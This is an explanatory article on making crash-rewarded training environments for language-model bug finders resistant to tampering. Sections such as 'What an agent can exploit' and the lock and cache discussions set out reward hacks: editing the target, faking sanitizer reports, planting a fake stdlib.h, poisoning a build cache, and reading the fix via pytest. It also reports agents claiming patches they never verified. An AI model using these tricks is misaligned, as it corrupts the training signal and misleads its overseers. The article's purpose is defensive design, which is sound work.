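# Tamper-resistant design of crash-rewarded environments for training bug finders

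## How does a crash become a training reward, and what can go wrong?

A bug finder is a language-model agent that developers train or use to find software bugs and demonstrate them by running code. In a crash-rewarded environment, the agent looks for a bug in a program, called the target, and earns a reward when an input it has written makes the target crash. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, software scores each attempt, and updates to the model's weights make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Making a crash-rewarded environment tamper-resistant means closing off the ways an agent can collect the reward without finding the bug the designer had in mind.

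Crashes are attractive as training rewards because a machine can check them. According to an account published by AI Engineer, a conference series, a speaker argued in a 2026 talk that security work suits reinforcement learning because many of its steps have an observable success condition. The speaker also put a correct oracle, the rule that decides success, first among the design problems. A crash oracle decides from an execution whether a crash has occurred.

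Most of this work concerns memory-safety bugs in C and C++, languages that let a program read or write memory outside the block it asked for. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which such bugs make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities.

### A crash and its report

Suppose a small C library reads images in a simple format. A file starts with a four-byte signature, followed by an optional comment, a header with the image's width and a checksum, and then the rows of pixels. The rows are compressed into pairs, each made up of a count and a value to repeat that many times. The library has two defects.

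```c
/* comment.c: runs as soon as the signature matches */
char *text = NULL;
if (len > 0) text = read_text(in, len);
if (text[0] == '#') skip_comment(in);   /* len == 0: text is still NULL */

/* row.c: runs only after the header's checksum matches */
uint8_t *row = malloc(width);
size_t out = 0;
while (out < width && has_bytes(in)) {
    uint8_t count = next_byte(in), value = next_byte(in);
    for (int i = 0; i < count; i++)
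        row[out++] = value;             /* no check that the run fits */
}
```

An empty comment leaves `text` at address zero, and the next line tries to read from there. A file of half a dozen bytes can trigger this null-pointer crash. The row decoder has a heap overflow. It calls `malloc` to reserve `width` bytes on the heap, the memory a program requests during execution, but a run longer than the space left in the row writes past the end. An attacker can sometimes use such a write to take control of the program, whereas a null-pointer read usually just stops it. A file reaches the row decoder only if its header has the right checksum.

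In a task built on this library, the overflow is the reference bug, the defect the designer intends the task to target. The empty comment causes an off-target crash, which is a real crash from a different defect.

A library cannot run on its own, so testers write a fuzz harness, a small entry program that feeds an input file to the part of the target under test. Fuzzing means running a program on many random or mutated inputs and watching for failures. LLVM, the compiler project behind the fuzzing library libFuzzer, describes the harness as a function that takes an array of bytes and does something interesting with them through the interface under test. LLVM calls this function a "fuzz target", which is easy to confuse with the target itself. The harness for the image library needs one line, a call to `parse_image` with the bytes of the file.

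A four-byte overflow may cause no visible failure, since the adjacent bytes may hold nothing important. Testers therefore compile the target with a sanitizer, compiler instrumentation that stops a program and prints a report when it detects an error. AddressSanitizer (ASan) catches out-of-bounds accesses and the use of freed memory, MemorySanitizer (MSan) catches the use of uninitialised values, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer (UBSan) catches operations whose behaviour the language does not define. As Trail of Bits' *Understanding AddressSanitizer* (2024) explains, ASan places strips of memory called redzones between objects and keeps records about the program's memory in a separate region called shadow memory. The instrumented program checks those records when it accesses memory, so a write into a redzone stops the run.

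For an image 16 pixels wide whose first run has a count of 20, the report would look roughly like this. The layout follows a test case from LLVM's code.

```
==4127==ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow on address 0x602000000020
WRITE of size 1 at 0x602000000020 thread T0
    #0 decode_row              row.c:30
    #1 parse_image             image.c:58
    #2 LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput  harness.c:5
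0x602000000020 is located 0 bytes after 16-byte region
allocated by thread T0 here:
    #0 malloc
    #1 decode_row              row.c:25
```

The first line gives the crash type, and the second gives the kind of access, here a one-byte write. The numbered lines below them are the stack trace. Frame #0 is the function where the error happened, and each later frame is the caller of the one above it, down to the harness. The last lines place the bad address directly after a 16-byte block and show where the program allocated that block. The crash signature consists of the crash type and the top frames from the project's own code. Here it is a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`.

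ASan exits at the first error it detects, with a non-zero exit code, so each run yields one report. For example, a file that starts with an empty comment crashes in the comment parser, whatever its rows contain. LLVM's *AddressSanitizer* documentation describes the early exit as deliberate, because memory corruption leaves the program in an inconsistent state and later reports could mislead. The documentation also claims that ASan does not produce false alarms, although it concedes that the check on containers such as `std::vector` is prone to them in some builds. A report is therefore good evidence of a genuine memory error somewhere in the target, but that may not be the error the task was about, and most problems with crash rewards start with this mismatch.

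### Bugs with known answers

Training requires many bugs with known answers, and the main source is OSS-Fuzz, the fuzzing service Google launched in 2016. It monitors open-source repositories, builds the software as new commits arrive, fuzzes the builds with sanitizers enabled, reports crashes and periodically checks whether developers have fixed them. By August 2025, it had covered more than 1,000 projects and had found and helped fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *ARVO* (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026). Each bug comes with a reproducer, an input file that makes the target crash (also called a "proof of concept", PoC, or "proof of vulnerability", PoV). Once developers fix the bug, there is also a patch.

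Old software is hard to rebuild because its dependencies move or vanish. In a comparison of methods, 63% of the historical versions that Mei and colleagues tried failed to build. Their ARVO dataset provides working builds for 6,138 bugs, 81% of those they attempted, across 311 C and C++ projects. Each entry includes the triggering input, the patch, and separate container images for the vulnerable and fixed versions, so a single command replays the crash.

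Mei and colleagues found wrong crash or fix data in 1,518 of 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records (14.5%), and put the accuracy of ARVO's own located patches at 89.4%. They also reported over 300 bugs that OSS-Fuzz had marked as fixed but nobody had repaired. Rewards computed from this data will reflect some of these errors. Designers who want more reliable data can use planted bugs, which someone deliberately inserts or puts back into a program, so the location and trigger are known. They can also compile in a canary, a check that records when the exact condition of a known bug becomes true. In the image library, a canary would fire when `count` exceeds `width - out`.

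CyberGym, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built at Berkeley, turns such records into 1,507 tasks from 188 projects. ARVO is the source of 1,368 of the tasks. The median codebase has 387,491 lines, and the median patch changes seven lines. There are four levels, and at each one the agent receives the files from the previous level plus more.

| Level | Files the agent receives | What that would be for the image library |
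|---|---|---|
| 0 | Source code of the vulnerable version | The library and nothing else |
| 1 | Plus a text description of the bug | "The row decoder does not check that a run fits in the row" |
| 2 | Plus the program's output when it ran on the stored reproducer | The ASan report above |
| 3 | Plus the patch and the source code of the fixed version | The added length check in `row.c` |

Level 1, the standard setting, uses descriptions that a language model rephrased from developers' commit messages, with a median length of 24 words. At every level the agent submits a single raw input file through a script, `submit.sh`, which sends it to a server. The server runs the vulnerable program on the file and returns the exit code and output, and the agent can revise and try again. General-purpose agents are prompted to stop at any nonzero exit code, an instruction that an empty comment would satisfy.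 But an input scores only if it passes a differential check, which requires it to crash the vulnerable version and not the patched one. The best result in 2025 was 22.0%. In late 2026, *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) audited a run in which the model GLM-5.3 passed 85.3% of the tasks.

### One rollout, from task text to policy update

Developers now use tasks of this kind for training as well as testing. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes reinforcement learning on bugs from OSS-Fuzz. The agent gets a project and a target bug and must construct an input that triggers that bug. Cybersecurity made up 4% of the training tasks. *Mastermind* (2026) presents a learning method for the same problem, based on the view that strong agents often know how to act but not which strategy to try.

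In a setup like Xiaomi's, the task text for the image library asks for a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`. The agent works in a workspace, the container in which it reads, writes and runs files. Xiaomi puts both the full source and the compiled harness there, whereas CyberGym gives the agent only source code and has it reach the vulnerable program through the submission script. The agent reads `row.c`, writes a short script to generate an image with a valid checksum and an overlong run, and runs the harness on the result. The first file might fail the checksum and cause no crash, in which case the agent corrects the script and tries again. When it is satisfied with the file, it submits it.

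Once the agent submits an input, it should have no influence on what follows. A verifier, a process outside the agent's reach, replays the submission and sets the reward. The careful way to do this is a clean replay, which runs the input on an untouched build of the target in a fresh sandbox. The crash oracle checks whether the target crashed, and a further rule checks whether it was the right crash. Xiaomi's verifier, for example, compares the crash type and location with those in the reference report. The reward is 1 if the submission passes and 0 if it fails. Assigning it completes one rollout, a full attempt by the agent at one task.

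The number then has to change the policy, which is the model in its role as the thing that picks the next action. Xiaomi uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. With 16 rollouts per task, the basic signal for rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} R_j$$

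Training raises the probability of the tokens the model produced in a rollout if the rollout's advantage, $A_i$, is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative, in proportion to the size of $A_i$. Each training step at Xiaomi covered 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 rollouts.

When every rollout in a group fails, the average reward is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This makes it hard to train on bugs that lie deep in a program. *R1-Fuzz* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by rewarding an input for how close its execution path came to a chosen branch of the program, even if nothing crashes. This gives a weak model something to learn from, but it rewards reaching code, so a designer who wants bugs still has to check for them somewhere.

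### Why a false accept costs more in training

A false accept is a wrong submission that earns the reward, and a false reject is a correct submission that the verifier refuses. Benchmarks have both kinds of error. When Ding and Wu required the GLM-5.3 submissions to hit the intended bug, the pass rate fell from 85.3% to 78.8%. That error is sizeable, but it doesn't harm the model, and anyone who kept the submissions can rescore them.

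In training, the error goes into the weights. Suppose that 3 of 16 rollouts on the image library find the overflow, 5 submit a file with an empty comment, and 8 produce no crash. The formula above gives these advantages:

| What the rollout submitted | Rollouts | Verifier accepts only the overflow | Verifier accepts any crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlong row | 3 | +0.81 | +0.50 |
| Empty comment | 5 | −0.19 | +0.50 |
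| No crash | 8 | −0.19 | −0.50 |

With the lax verifier, the update reinforces the empty comment as strongly per rollout as the real solution, and more strongly in total because more rollouts found it. Some of the eight rollouts that produced nothing may have been halfway to a valid checksum, and the update now discourages all eight more than twice as strongly. On the next pass, more rollouts will submit the comment, which raises the pass rate on the developer's chart. If all 16 submit it, the advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from the task; Xiaomi's sampler filters out such all-pass groups. False rejects are also harmful, because giving a correct input a reward of 0 pushes the policy away from the behaviour that produced it.

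The evidence is mixed on how readily models learn such habits. *Capability-Oriented Training Induced Alignment Risk* trained models on four "vulnerability games", each with a deliberate loophole, and found that they consistently learned to exploit the loopholes. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit learned to cheat very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for cheats. GPT-OSS models fine-tuned on some of the exploits also made more use of others that the training had left out. Crash rewards are probably nearer the easily exploited end of this range, because a bug finder runs into shallow crashes all the time in its ordinary work, whereas a model solving coding problems has to stumble on an odd trick before training can reinforce it.

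### What an agent can exploit

A reward hack is behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task the designer intended. In a crash-rewarded environment, these hacks differ in what the agent exploits: files it can change, the check itself, information it should not have, or bugs easier than the intended ones.

An agent that can change the target's files can write a crash into the first line of `parse_image` and then submit any image. Similarly, in the coding environments of *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a model could add a file that patches the test report to show "passed". An agent can also leave the target unchanged and fake the evidence that the verifier checks for, for instance by printing text formatted like a sanitizer report or by forcing a non-zero exit code. It can also use information it should not have, such as the stored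 reproducer or the later fix. Xiaomi caught a coding agent installing a newer release of the testing tool pytest to read the repair it was supposed to write. Finally, an agent can submit a genuine crash from an easier bug than the intended one, and Xiaomi reports that complex C and C++ projects expose dozens of reachable crash paths.

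## Why accept only an input file from the agent?

An agent can tamper only with what the designer lets it submit. The narrowest interface accepts one file of raw bytes, and the verifier supplies everything else: the target build, the harness, the command line, the sanitizer options, and the time and memory limits. For the image library, the agent submits an image of perhaps 40 bytes, and the clean replay takes nothing else from the workspace. If the agent edited `row.c` or wrote a fake sanitizer log in its workspace, neither reaches the replay.

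The settings used to run the program on the file need as much protection as the program itself. For example, libFuzzer has an option that reports a crash whenever a single `malloc` call asks for more than a chosen number of megabytes. An agent that could set this limit to 1 could earn the reward with a harmless image two million pixels wide. It could also set the time limit to one second and submit an image that is slow to process.

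An agent that can submit only bytes can still write code to generate them. The script stays in the workspace, and only its output goes to the verifier. The stored reproducers in CyberGym range from a few bytes to over 1 MB, and the agents Wang and colleagues tested wrote Python and Bash scripts to build the more complex inputs. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), the firm's entry in a bug-finding competition had language models write Python programs to generate inputs.

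### What wider interfaces let in

Accepting more than an input file usually gives the agent control over something the verifier would otherwise set, or removes the execution check altogether. Wider interfaces do have legitimate uses, since a script can start the target with unusual options and a written claim can describe a bug that is hard to trigger.

| What the agent hands in | What it controls beyond the bytes | A cheat on the image library |
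|---|---|---|
| Raw bytes | Nothing | Submit an empty comment, a real but off-target crash |
| A script | Which commands run | Print a saved ASan report and exit with an error code |
| A compiled program that calls the library | How the library's functions are called | Call `decode_row` directly and skip the checksum |
| A modified repository | The target itself | Add a null-pointer read to `parse_image` |
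| A written claim | The whole of the evidence | Describe a plausible overflow that does not exist |

The compiled program is the hardest of these cheats to spot. If the agent's own code passes an overlong run directly to `decode_row`, ASan prints a real heap-buffer-overflow in the right function. But the agent has skipped the checksum, the hard part of the task, and hasn't shown that any image file can reach the bug.

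Written claims have the opposite problem, since nothing runs. In *Teaching AI to Find Real Vulnerabilities*, the security researcher David Brumley (2026) reports that models readily claim to have hacked a target without demonstrating it. He argues that an input that makes the program misbehave can distinguish a discovery from a hallucination, while naming a suspicious function cannot.

The AI Cyber Challenge, which Trail of Bits entered, shows how much policing each interface needs. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the competition from 2023 to 2025 for automated systems that find and repair bugs. The final accepted crashing inputs, patches and written judgments. DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) has one rule about what a crashing input must show, which is that the problem lies in the target's source code and not just in the harness.

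The rules for patches are much longer. The guide banned patches that edit the harness to fix a bug, edit the functional tests to pass them, or start a new process to hide from the sanitizer. It gave removing every call to `free` as an example of an unacceptable fix for a double free. A repair task has to accept source changes and the risks that come with them, but a bug-finding task can avoid those risks.

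For the written judgments, the organisers sent out reports of suspected bugs and each system answered "correct" or "incorrect". It also had to attach an explanation, but the only stated requirement was that the text not be empty. A coin flip would have been right about half the time. A right answer earned at most 1 point, compared with 2 for a working input and 6 for a patch.

An agent that can submit only an input file can still fake a crash report if the image parser repeats the file's comment in an error message. The agent can write a comment that looks like an ASan report, and the text will appear in the verifier's log. A verifier that searches the output for a phrase such as "heap-buffer-overflow" would then reward a file that caused no crash.

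### The submission format in the AI Cyber Challenge

For the image library, a submission in the format of the competition's final would look like this:

```json
{
  "testcase": "<the image file, encoded as base64 text>",
  "fuzzer_name": "parse_image_harness",
  "sanitizer": "address",
  "architecture": "x86_64"
}
```

The request's URL identified the task, DARPA accepted only one architecture, and all inputs ran under libFuzzer. Besides the input bytes, a system therefore chose only the harness and the sanitizer. Both choices were necessary because a project can have several harnesses, and because ASan and MSan need separate builds. Each task listed the valid options and the organisers rejected any others, so a system could pick a build without altering it.

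The organisers then tried to reproduce the crash with the same tooling they had given the teams. An input scored only if it crashed the target reliably, but almost any kind of crash qualified. The competitor lkmidas (2025) notes that timeouts and running out of memory counted alongside sanitizer reports.

The scoring guide does not limit file size or the number of submissions. Each task had a deadline, and the value of an input fell steadily from 2 points to 1 over the time allowed. Each system also had a budget of $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of the final, and submissions made after a system had exhausted its budget did not score.

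A training environment probably needs a limit on input file size, if only to protect the machines that replay the files, but the limit should be generous. In 65.7% of CyberGym's tasks, the reproducer is longer than 100 bytes, and the agents in the original tests solved only around 10% of these tasks. A tight limit would therefore remove many of the tasks from which agents have the most left to learn.

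A size limit also does little against resource exhaustion. An image of under 100 bytes can declare a width of three billion pixels, and the row decoder will then try to allocate 3 GB, more than libFuzzer's default limit allows. Not counting timeouts and memory exhaustion as crashes is more effective, but it can cause false rejects. Ding and Wu, who did not count timeouts as crashes in their run, describe a CyberGym task where the bug is a missing check on a negative length and the stored report is an out-of-memory error.

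### How many tries, and which one counts?

Agents need to test their files. In one CyberGym transcript, an agent's first image did not crash the parser, so it added a single null byte and got a heap overflow. Wang and colleagues allowed 100 steps per task. Ding and Wu let the agent call the submission script any number of times within four hours. The agent could have learned nearly as much from compiling the source and running the program itself. Repeated tries become a problem when each one can also earn the reward.

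Suppose the image library has many shallow defects, and each crashing file that a guessing agent submits has a 10% chance of hitting the reference bug. Only the verifier has the information to identify the right crash. If any submission can earn the reward, the agent's chance of success after $n$ independent files is $1 - 0.9^n$, compared with 10% if it must declare one file as its answer.

| Crashing files submitted | Any file may earn the reward | One declared file counts |
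|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 20 | 88% | 10% |

If any submitted file can earn the reward, training does little to favor reading the code over guessing. In a group of 16 rollouts where 4 work out the bug from the source and 12 submit 20 guesses each, about 14.5 rollouts earn the reward on average under this rule, and a rollout that worked out the bug gets an advantage of only about +0.09. If each rollout must declare one file, about 5 rollouts pass and the advantage is about +0.68.

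In CyberGym's main comparison of eleven models, the best model solved 17.9% of the tasks, but 27.2% were solved by at least one model. This suggests how much extra attempts can add, though repeated tries by a single model would probably add less, because different models fail on different tasks.

CyberGym's leaderboard guidance now requires scoring on the final submission. In the run that Ding and Wu audited, the agent wrote its answer to `FINAL_POC`, and only that file counted. Scoring one file also leaves a single input per task to examine to determine which bug the agent hit. However, an agent can find the right input and run out of time before declaring it. A designer can reduce this risk by letting the agent save a provisional answer early and overwrite it later.

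Requiring the agent to declare one file works only if earlier submissions don't reveal the verdict. If the submission script also reported whether each file crashed the patched version, the guessing agent could submit 20 files and declare the one that passed, and its success rate would return to 88%. CyberGym's script avoids this leak because it runs files only on the vulnerable version.

The AI Cyber Challenge took another approach. After each submission, a system could ask for its status and learn whether the input had passed or failed, but every failure to reproduce cost something. DARPA multiplied a team's whole score on a challenge, patches included, by

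$$AM = 1 - (1 - r)^4$$

where $r$ is the share of accurate submissions among all those that counted as accurate or inaccurate. With one success and one failure the multiplier is 0.94, so an occasional mistake is cheap. With nine failures it falls to 0.34, and with 99 to 0.04. DARPA gives the aim as discouraging brute force and the use of the scoring system as an oracle. Server errors and malformed submissions carried no penalty. When a system sent several inputs for the same bug, only the last one scored.

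The multiplier would be weaker in a training task with a single bug. An agent that has found nothing has a score of zero, so a smaller multiplier doesn't lower its score. A lucky hit after 99 failures still scores slightly higher than giving up, and group-relative training would reinforce it. For such tasks, it is safer to have the agent declare its answer without seeing a verdict first.

### Targets that do not fit in one file

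Accepting only an input file works well for a program that reads a file, processes it and stops, but poorly for an interpreter, whose input is itself a program. For V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, the agent's file is a script that runs inside the target, which makes some of the cheats of a script interface possible again. The script can loop forever to cause a timeout, allocate memory until it runs out, or call `quit` in V8's test shell to end the process with any exit code. A verifier for an interpreter therefore has to ignore timeouts, memory exhaustion and exit codes, and require a sanitizer report or something stronger. Brumley describes ExploitBench, a V8 benchmark that checks 16 separate capabilities, from triggering a bug through reading and writing memory to running arbitrary code.

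Other programs need several files at once, such as a document and the font it loads. A harness can split one string of bytes into pieces, but the agent then has to learn a format that exists only in that harness. Accepting an archive is simpler, though the verifier then has to unpack it. The competition's challenges included an unpacking bug in Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. DARPA explains that the program extracted a file under an unchecked name taken from inside the container, so the name could point outside the intended folder. A verifier with the same flaw would let the agent overwrite the target.

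Operating-system kernels and network services respond to sequences of requests. Designers can encode a sequence in a file, as the competition did for its kernel challenges. Google (2024) describes how the challenge program read a file into memory and passed the bytes to a harness. Google's fuzzing setup ran each input as a series of system calls, then searched the kernel's log for sanitizer reports. A network harness can feed recorded messages to the protocol code in the same way, but it loses the timing between messages and so misses many bugs that depend on two clients acting at once.

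A single input file cannot reliably expose some bugs. A race between two threads may crash the program in one run in ten, which would usually fail the competition's requirement of reliable reproduction. Other bugs appear only with a particular configuration or with data left over from an earlier run. Logic flaws and cryptographic weaknesses often cause no crash, and Wang and colleagues leave them to future work.

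There is also code that no harness reaches. DARPA planned separate challenges for such code, but kept them out of the scores. An environment that trained agents on this code would have to accept harnesses written by the agent, then judge whether a crash came from a bug or from the harness calling a function in a way no real program would.

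## Should the agent be able to change the source code and build scripts?

Because a clean replay uses only the submitted file, an agent can't earn a false reward by editing the rest of its workspace. Designers often lock the source code and build files anyway. The lock interferes with normal bug hunting, in which people often add print statements, rebuild with different compiler options and step through the code in a debugger.

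### What a lock has to cover

A compiled target's behaviour depends on how it is built as well as on its source files. For the image library, a designer would also have to lock `harness.c`, the build script with its compiler flags, and the folders where the compiler looks for headers. Suppose the agent can't edit `row.c` but can add a file to the project's own include folder, which the compiler searches before the system's. It adds a `stdlib.h` that includes the real one and then redefines `malloc` to reserve half the bytes requested. After a rebuild, any ordinary image causes a heap-buffer-overflow in `decode_row`, with the same crash signature as the reference bug. For repair tasks, the designer would also have to lock the test files and the script that runs them.

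The strongest way to stop the agent from changing the source code is to mount the source folder read-only in its container. The operating system then blocks every write to the folder, even from an administrator account, unless the agent has the privilege to remount it. But many C projects write their compiled files next to the source, so a read-only mount also stops the agent from building them in that folder.

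A less strict protection is to run the agent under a separate, ordinary user account that can read the protected files but not change them, while the administrator owns them. This fails if the agent's account owns the folder, because on Unix systems the owner of a folder can normally delete any file in it and put another in its place. An ordinary account also can't install system packages, which agents tend to do. In a transcript that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent found that the hex viewer `xxd` was missing and installed it before looking at a sample file. The designer can install such tools in advance. A version of the benchmark by Wang and colleagues packaged for Inspect, the UK government's evaluation framework, includes some cybersecurity tools and gives the agent no internet access.

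Checksums detect changes but don't prevent them. The designer hashes every protected file before the rollout and again afterwards, then compares the hashes. An agent can defeat this by restoring a file before the second hash, and the check would miss the fake `stdlib.h` because a new file has no earlier hash. Checksums are most useful when the verifier has to take files from the workspace and needs to know which ones changed.

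The fourth option is to protect the original source and build files and give the agent a scratch copy that it can edit and rebuild as it likes. This restores most of the abilities the agent loses when the files are locked.

### Three amounts of access

According to *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem* by depthfirst, a company that sells an automated security system, the agent in the standard CyberGym setup can learn about the program only by reading its source code and seeing whether a submitted input crashes it. Xiaomi also describes CyberGym as restricting agents to source-only analysis.

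CyberGym's documentation describes a looser arrangement, in which the agent receives the source as an archive it can unpack and edit, and can read the sanitizer report in the server's reply after a crash. Wang and colleagues observed agents building the target from the instructions in its codebase and testing it dynamically. CyberGym doesn't provide a ready-made build, but an agent with a compiler and the right dependencies can make one. Many agents can't, because old projects are hard to build and an agent without internet access can't download a missing library.

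This design keeps the agent's edits from reaching the server. It also keeps the agent's container small, since only the server needs the compiled targets, which take up about 10 TB for all the tasks. Its weakness is that when an image doesn't crash the library, the server returns a normal exit, and the agent can't tell whether the checksum was wrong or the run was too short.

Xiaomi says it added the compiled harness because a human researcher would run the target under a debugger, inspect memory and build new inputs based on what the program does. With the binary, the agent can stop the image library at the checksum comparison and read the expected value from memory. It can also try thousands of files without sending anything to a server. Adding print statements still requires a rebuild, so the binary alone doesn't support everything a bug hunter does.

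In *CyberGym-E2E*, Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026) go further and put the agent inside the project's build environment. They criticise CyberGym and other benchmarks for giving agents read-only access to the code, sometimes with a limited tool for rebuilding or testing, because engineers don't use coding agents that way. Their benchmark has 920 bugs from 139 projects. In its main setting, the agent must find a bug, write an input that triggers it and write a patch. The script `validate.py` compiles the project and reports to the agent whether its input crashes the target and whether its patch stops the crash.

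With this much access, the designer has to lock particular files. In the final evaluation, the agent can't change the test source folders, the files that build the tests or the scripts that run them. Shi and colleagues checked 200 runs by Claude Opus 4.5 for signs of cheating. In the failed runs, they found agents claiming patches they had never verified and emphasizing early successes while saying little about failed checks. They don't report how often either happened. Both behaviors misrepresent the work, which locking files can't prevent, but a verifier that ignores written claims won't reward them.

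Shi and colleagues also had trouble building the environment, because current agent software typically needs a C standard library newer than version 2.28, while many of the bugs come from systems as old as Ubuntu 16.04. They had to move those projects to a newer system and confirm that the stored reproducer still passed the differential check. They used a coding agent to get the projects' tests to build and run, and this step cut the set from about 1,200 candidates to about 800. Some candidates were dropped because of compilation problems, and others because the agent made "excessively invasive changes to build scripts", although it had no reward to gain from them.

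| Design | What the agent can learn from a failed input | Where its edits could affect the reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source and a submission server (CyberGym) | Exit code and output, unless it manages its own build | Nowhere | Slow diagnosis of failed inputs |
| Source and compiled harness (MiMo-V2.6) | Memory contents and the path through the code, using a debugger | The local binary, if the verifier reuses it | A separate runtime environment for each task |
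| Full build environment (CyberGym-E2E) | Anything a developer could find out | Tests and build files, if the designer leaves them open | Old toolchains, compile time and more files to lock |

### What runtime access is worth

The most detailed figures on runtime access come from depthfirst, which has a commercial interest in showing that good engineering around a model matters. It ran GPT-5 on a development set of 50 CyberGym tasks, adding improvements one after another.

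| Change to the system | Success on the development set |
|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 30% |
| Better instructions, mainly an explanation that the harness will crash on the right input | about 38% |
| A file editor and a tool to recompile the target | about 41% |
| A separate agent that adds debug statements before the search begins | 48% |
| Subagents for small jobs such as instrumenting one file | about 51% |

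The first improvement came from an explanation and required no new access. Agents had been concluding that the harness was broken when their inputs failed, and the explanation kept them trying. The editor and recompile tool then added only about three points, because the agent mostly ignored them and kept reading code and making quick attempts. The larger gain came when depthfirst gave one agent the sole job of tracing data from the harness to the vulnerable function and adding debug statements along the way.

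These debug statements are simple. In the image library, one line inside the inner loop of `decode_row` would do:

```c
fprintf(stderr, "DEBUG out=%zu count=%d\n", out, count);
```

If a test image prints nothing, the file never reached the row decoder, and the agent should look at the checksum. If it prints `out=12 count=3`, the file reached the decoder, but the run is too short to overflow a 16-byte row. The official build would have exited normally in both cases.

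The figures are weaker evidence for runtime access than they look. With 50 tasks, each is worth two points, so the recompile tool accounts for one or two tasks and all the later steps for about five more. The instrumentation agent also wrote a summary of the constraints an input had to meet, which might have helped without any recompiling. The whole system reached about 53% on roughly 1,320 other tasks, so the overall gain was not due to chance on the small set, but depthfirst reports no run of the final system without the recompile tool. Some kinds of access did not help. Compiler flags that record which code ran produced too much noise, and the debugger gdb was too unwieldy for the model to use reliably, which counts somewhat against Xiaomi's case for the bare binary.

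Models have also improved. depthfirst's *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* reports that Anthropic's Mythos scored 83.1% in April 2026 and that several companies now claim more than 90%. A strong model may not need a recompile tool for most of these tasks, or may use gdb well. No comparison of access designs using current models settles this.

For training, the more interesting finding is probably that the agent didn't use the tools it had. Reinforcement learning could teach it to use them, but only if the environment lets it instrument the program and rollouts that do so pass more often than rollouts that guess.

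### Why edits in the workspace cannot earn reward

The case for allowing edits rests on how the verifier computes the reward. Let $B_0$ be the verifier's build of the target, made from clean source before the rollout, and let $x$ be the submitted file. The reward is then

$$R = V(x, B_0)$$

where $V$ stands for the verifier's fixed procedure of replaying the file and judging the crash. The state of the workspace does not appear in the formula. An agent can install the fake `stdlib.h` or replace the compiler, and neither changes $B_0$. The edits can influence the reward only by helping the agent choose a better $x$, which is what debugging is for.

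depthfirst relied on this argument. Its agent could edit the target and rebuild it, so it could have written a crash straight into the code. For the final evaluation, the company therefore ran every input again on the original, unmodified harness. Some of the development scores may not have had this check, since depthfirst describes it only for the final evaluation.

The formula holds only if $B_0$ is independent of the workspace, and shared storage can break that independence without anyone noticing. For example, many build systems cache compiled files so they can skip unchanged code. If the agent's container and the machine that builds $B_0$ share a writable cache, the agent can replace the cached version of `row.c` with a sabotaged one, and the next clean build will include it. A read-only source folder would not stop this, because the attack doesn't change the source.

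The argument also fails in repair tasks such as those in CyberGym-E2E, where the submission is a change to the code. The verifier then needs its own protection against tampering. It can reject any patch that touches a protected path, or apply the patch to a clean copy and restore the original test files before running them. The same goes for any partial reward measured in the workspace. If a designer rewards reaching a chosen branch, as R1-Fuzz does, and measures coverage with the agent's own build, the agent can earn the reward by moving the branch to the first line of the program.

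### What read-only protection still adds

Even with a sound verifier, an agent can mislead itself by editing the source. Suppose it deletes the checksum test from its copy of the image library to reach the row decoder faster. It finds an overlong run that crashes the program, then submits the file without fixing the checksum. The verifier correctly gives it 0, and if other rollouts in the group pass, training discourages everything this one did, including its correct reading of `row.c`. Outside training, the same mistake produces a bug report that wastes a maintainer's time, since the file crashes only the agent's altered copy.

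A protected build next to the scratch copy prevents most of these mistakes, because the agent can try its final file on a program it hasn't changed. The workspace might look like this:

```
/src       read-only   library, harness.c and build script
/out       read-only   compiled harness, same build as the verifier's
/scratch   writable    copy of /src, for edits and rebuilds
/answer    writable    the one file that counts
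```

The protected build also catches mismatched sanitizers. In CyberGym, 287 tasks involve the use of uninitialised memory and so need MSan. An agent that rebuilds such a target with ASan will see no crash from a correct input, and one that rebuilds an ASan target with MSan may find a crash that the verifier can't detect. Mixing the two can also break the build. In CyberGym-E2E, Shi and colleagues warn agents about linker errors from conflicts between sanitizers and tell them to find their own workarounds, which is hard without some freedom to change how the target builds.

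Separate folders also make it easier to review transcripts for cheating. An agent with a scratch copy has little honest reason to write to `/src`, so a refused write there is worth checking. With a single editable folder, a reviewer would have to work out whether the agent changed a line in `row.c` to debug or to plant a crash. This problem is worse in coding tasks, because the agent's edits are the submission and some agents tamper with tests.

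### When to provide a scratch copy

Compile time is the main reason to withhold a scratch copy. Shi and colleagues give their agents 90 minutes per task and tell them to allow 20 minutes for a validation run that compiles the project, so four such runs would use nearly all of the time. More time helped Claude Opus 4.5, which, with no cap on cost, found a bug and patched it correctly in 13.9% of tasks after 30 minutes, 23.2% after 60 and 34.1% after 90. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely gained from the extra time.

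If 4% of the tasks in each of Xiaomi's training steps were bug-finding tasks, a step would include about 1,000 such rollouts. If each rollout rebuilt its target three times at ten minutes a build, compiling would take 500 machine-hours per step. A designer can cut this time sharply by including the compiled files in the scratch copy, so that a change to `row.c` only requires recompiling that file and relinking the program. Changing a compiler flag would still require recompiling everything.

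A scratch copy of the source and build scripts is the better choice when a bug lies behind several layers of parsing, the project rebuilds quickly, and the verifier keeps its own build. For shallow bugs, or for projects that take half an hour to compile, the source and a protected binary are probably enough. If the verifier has to run inside the agent's container, the lock on the source and build files is all that protects the reward, and a writable copy is safe only if the agent cannot make the verifier use it.

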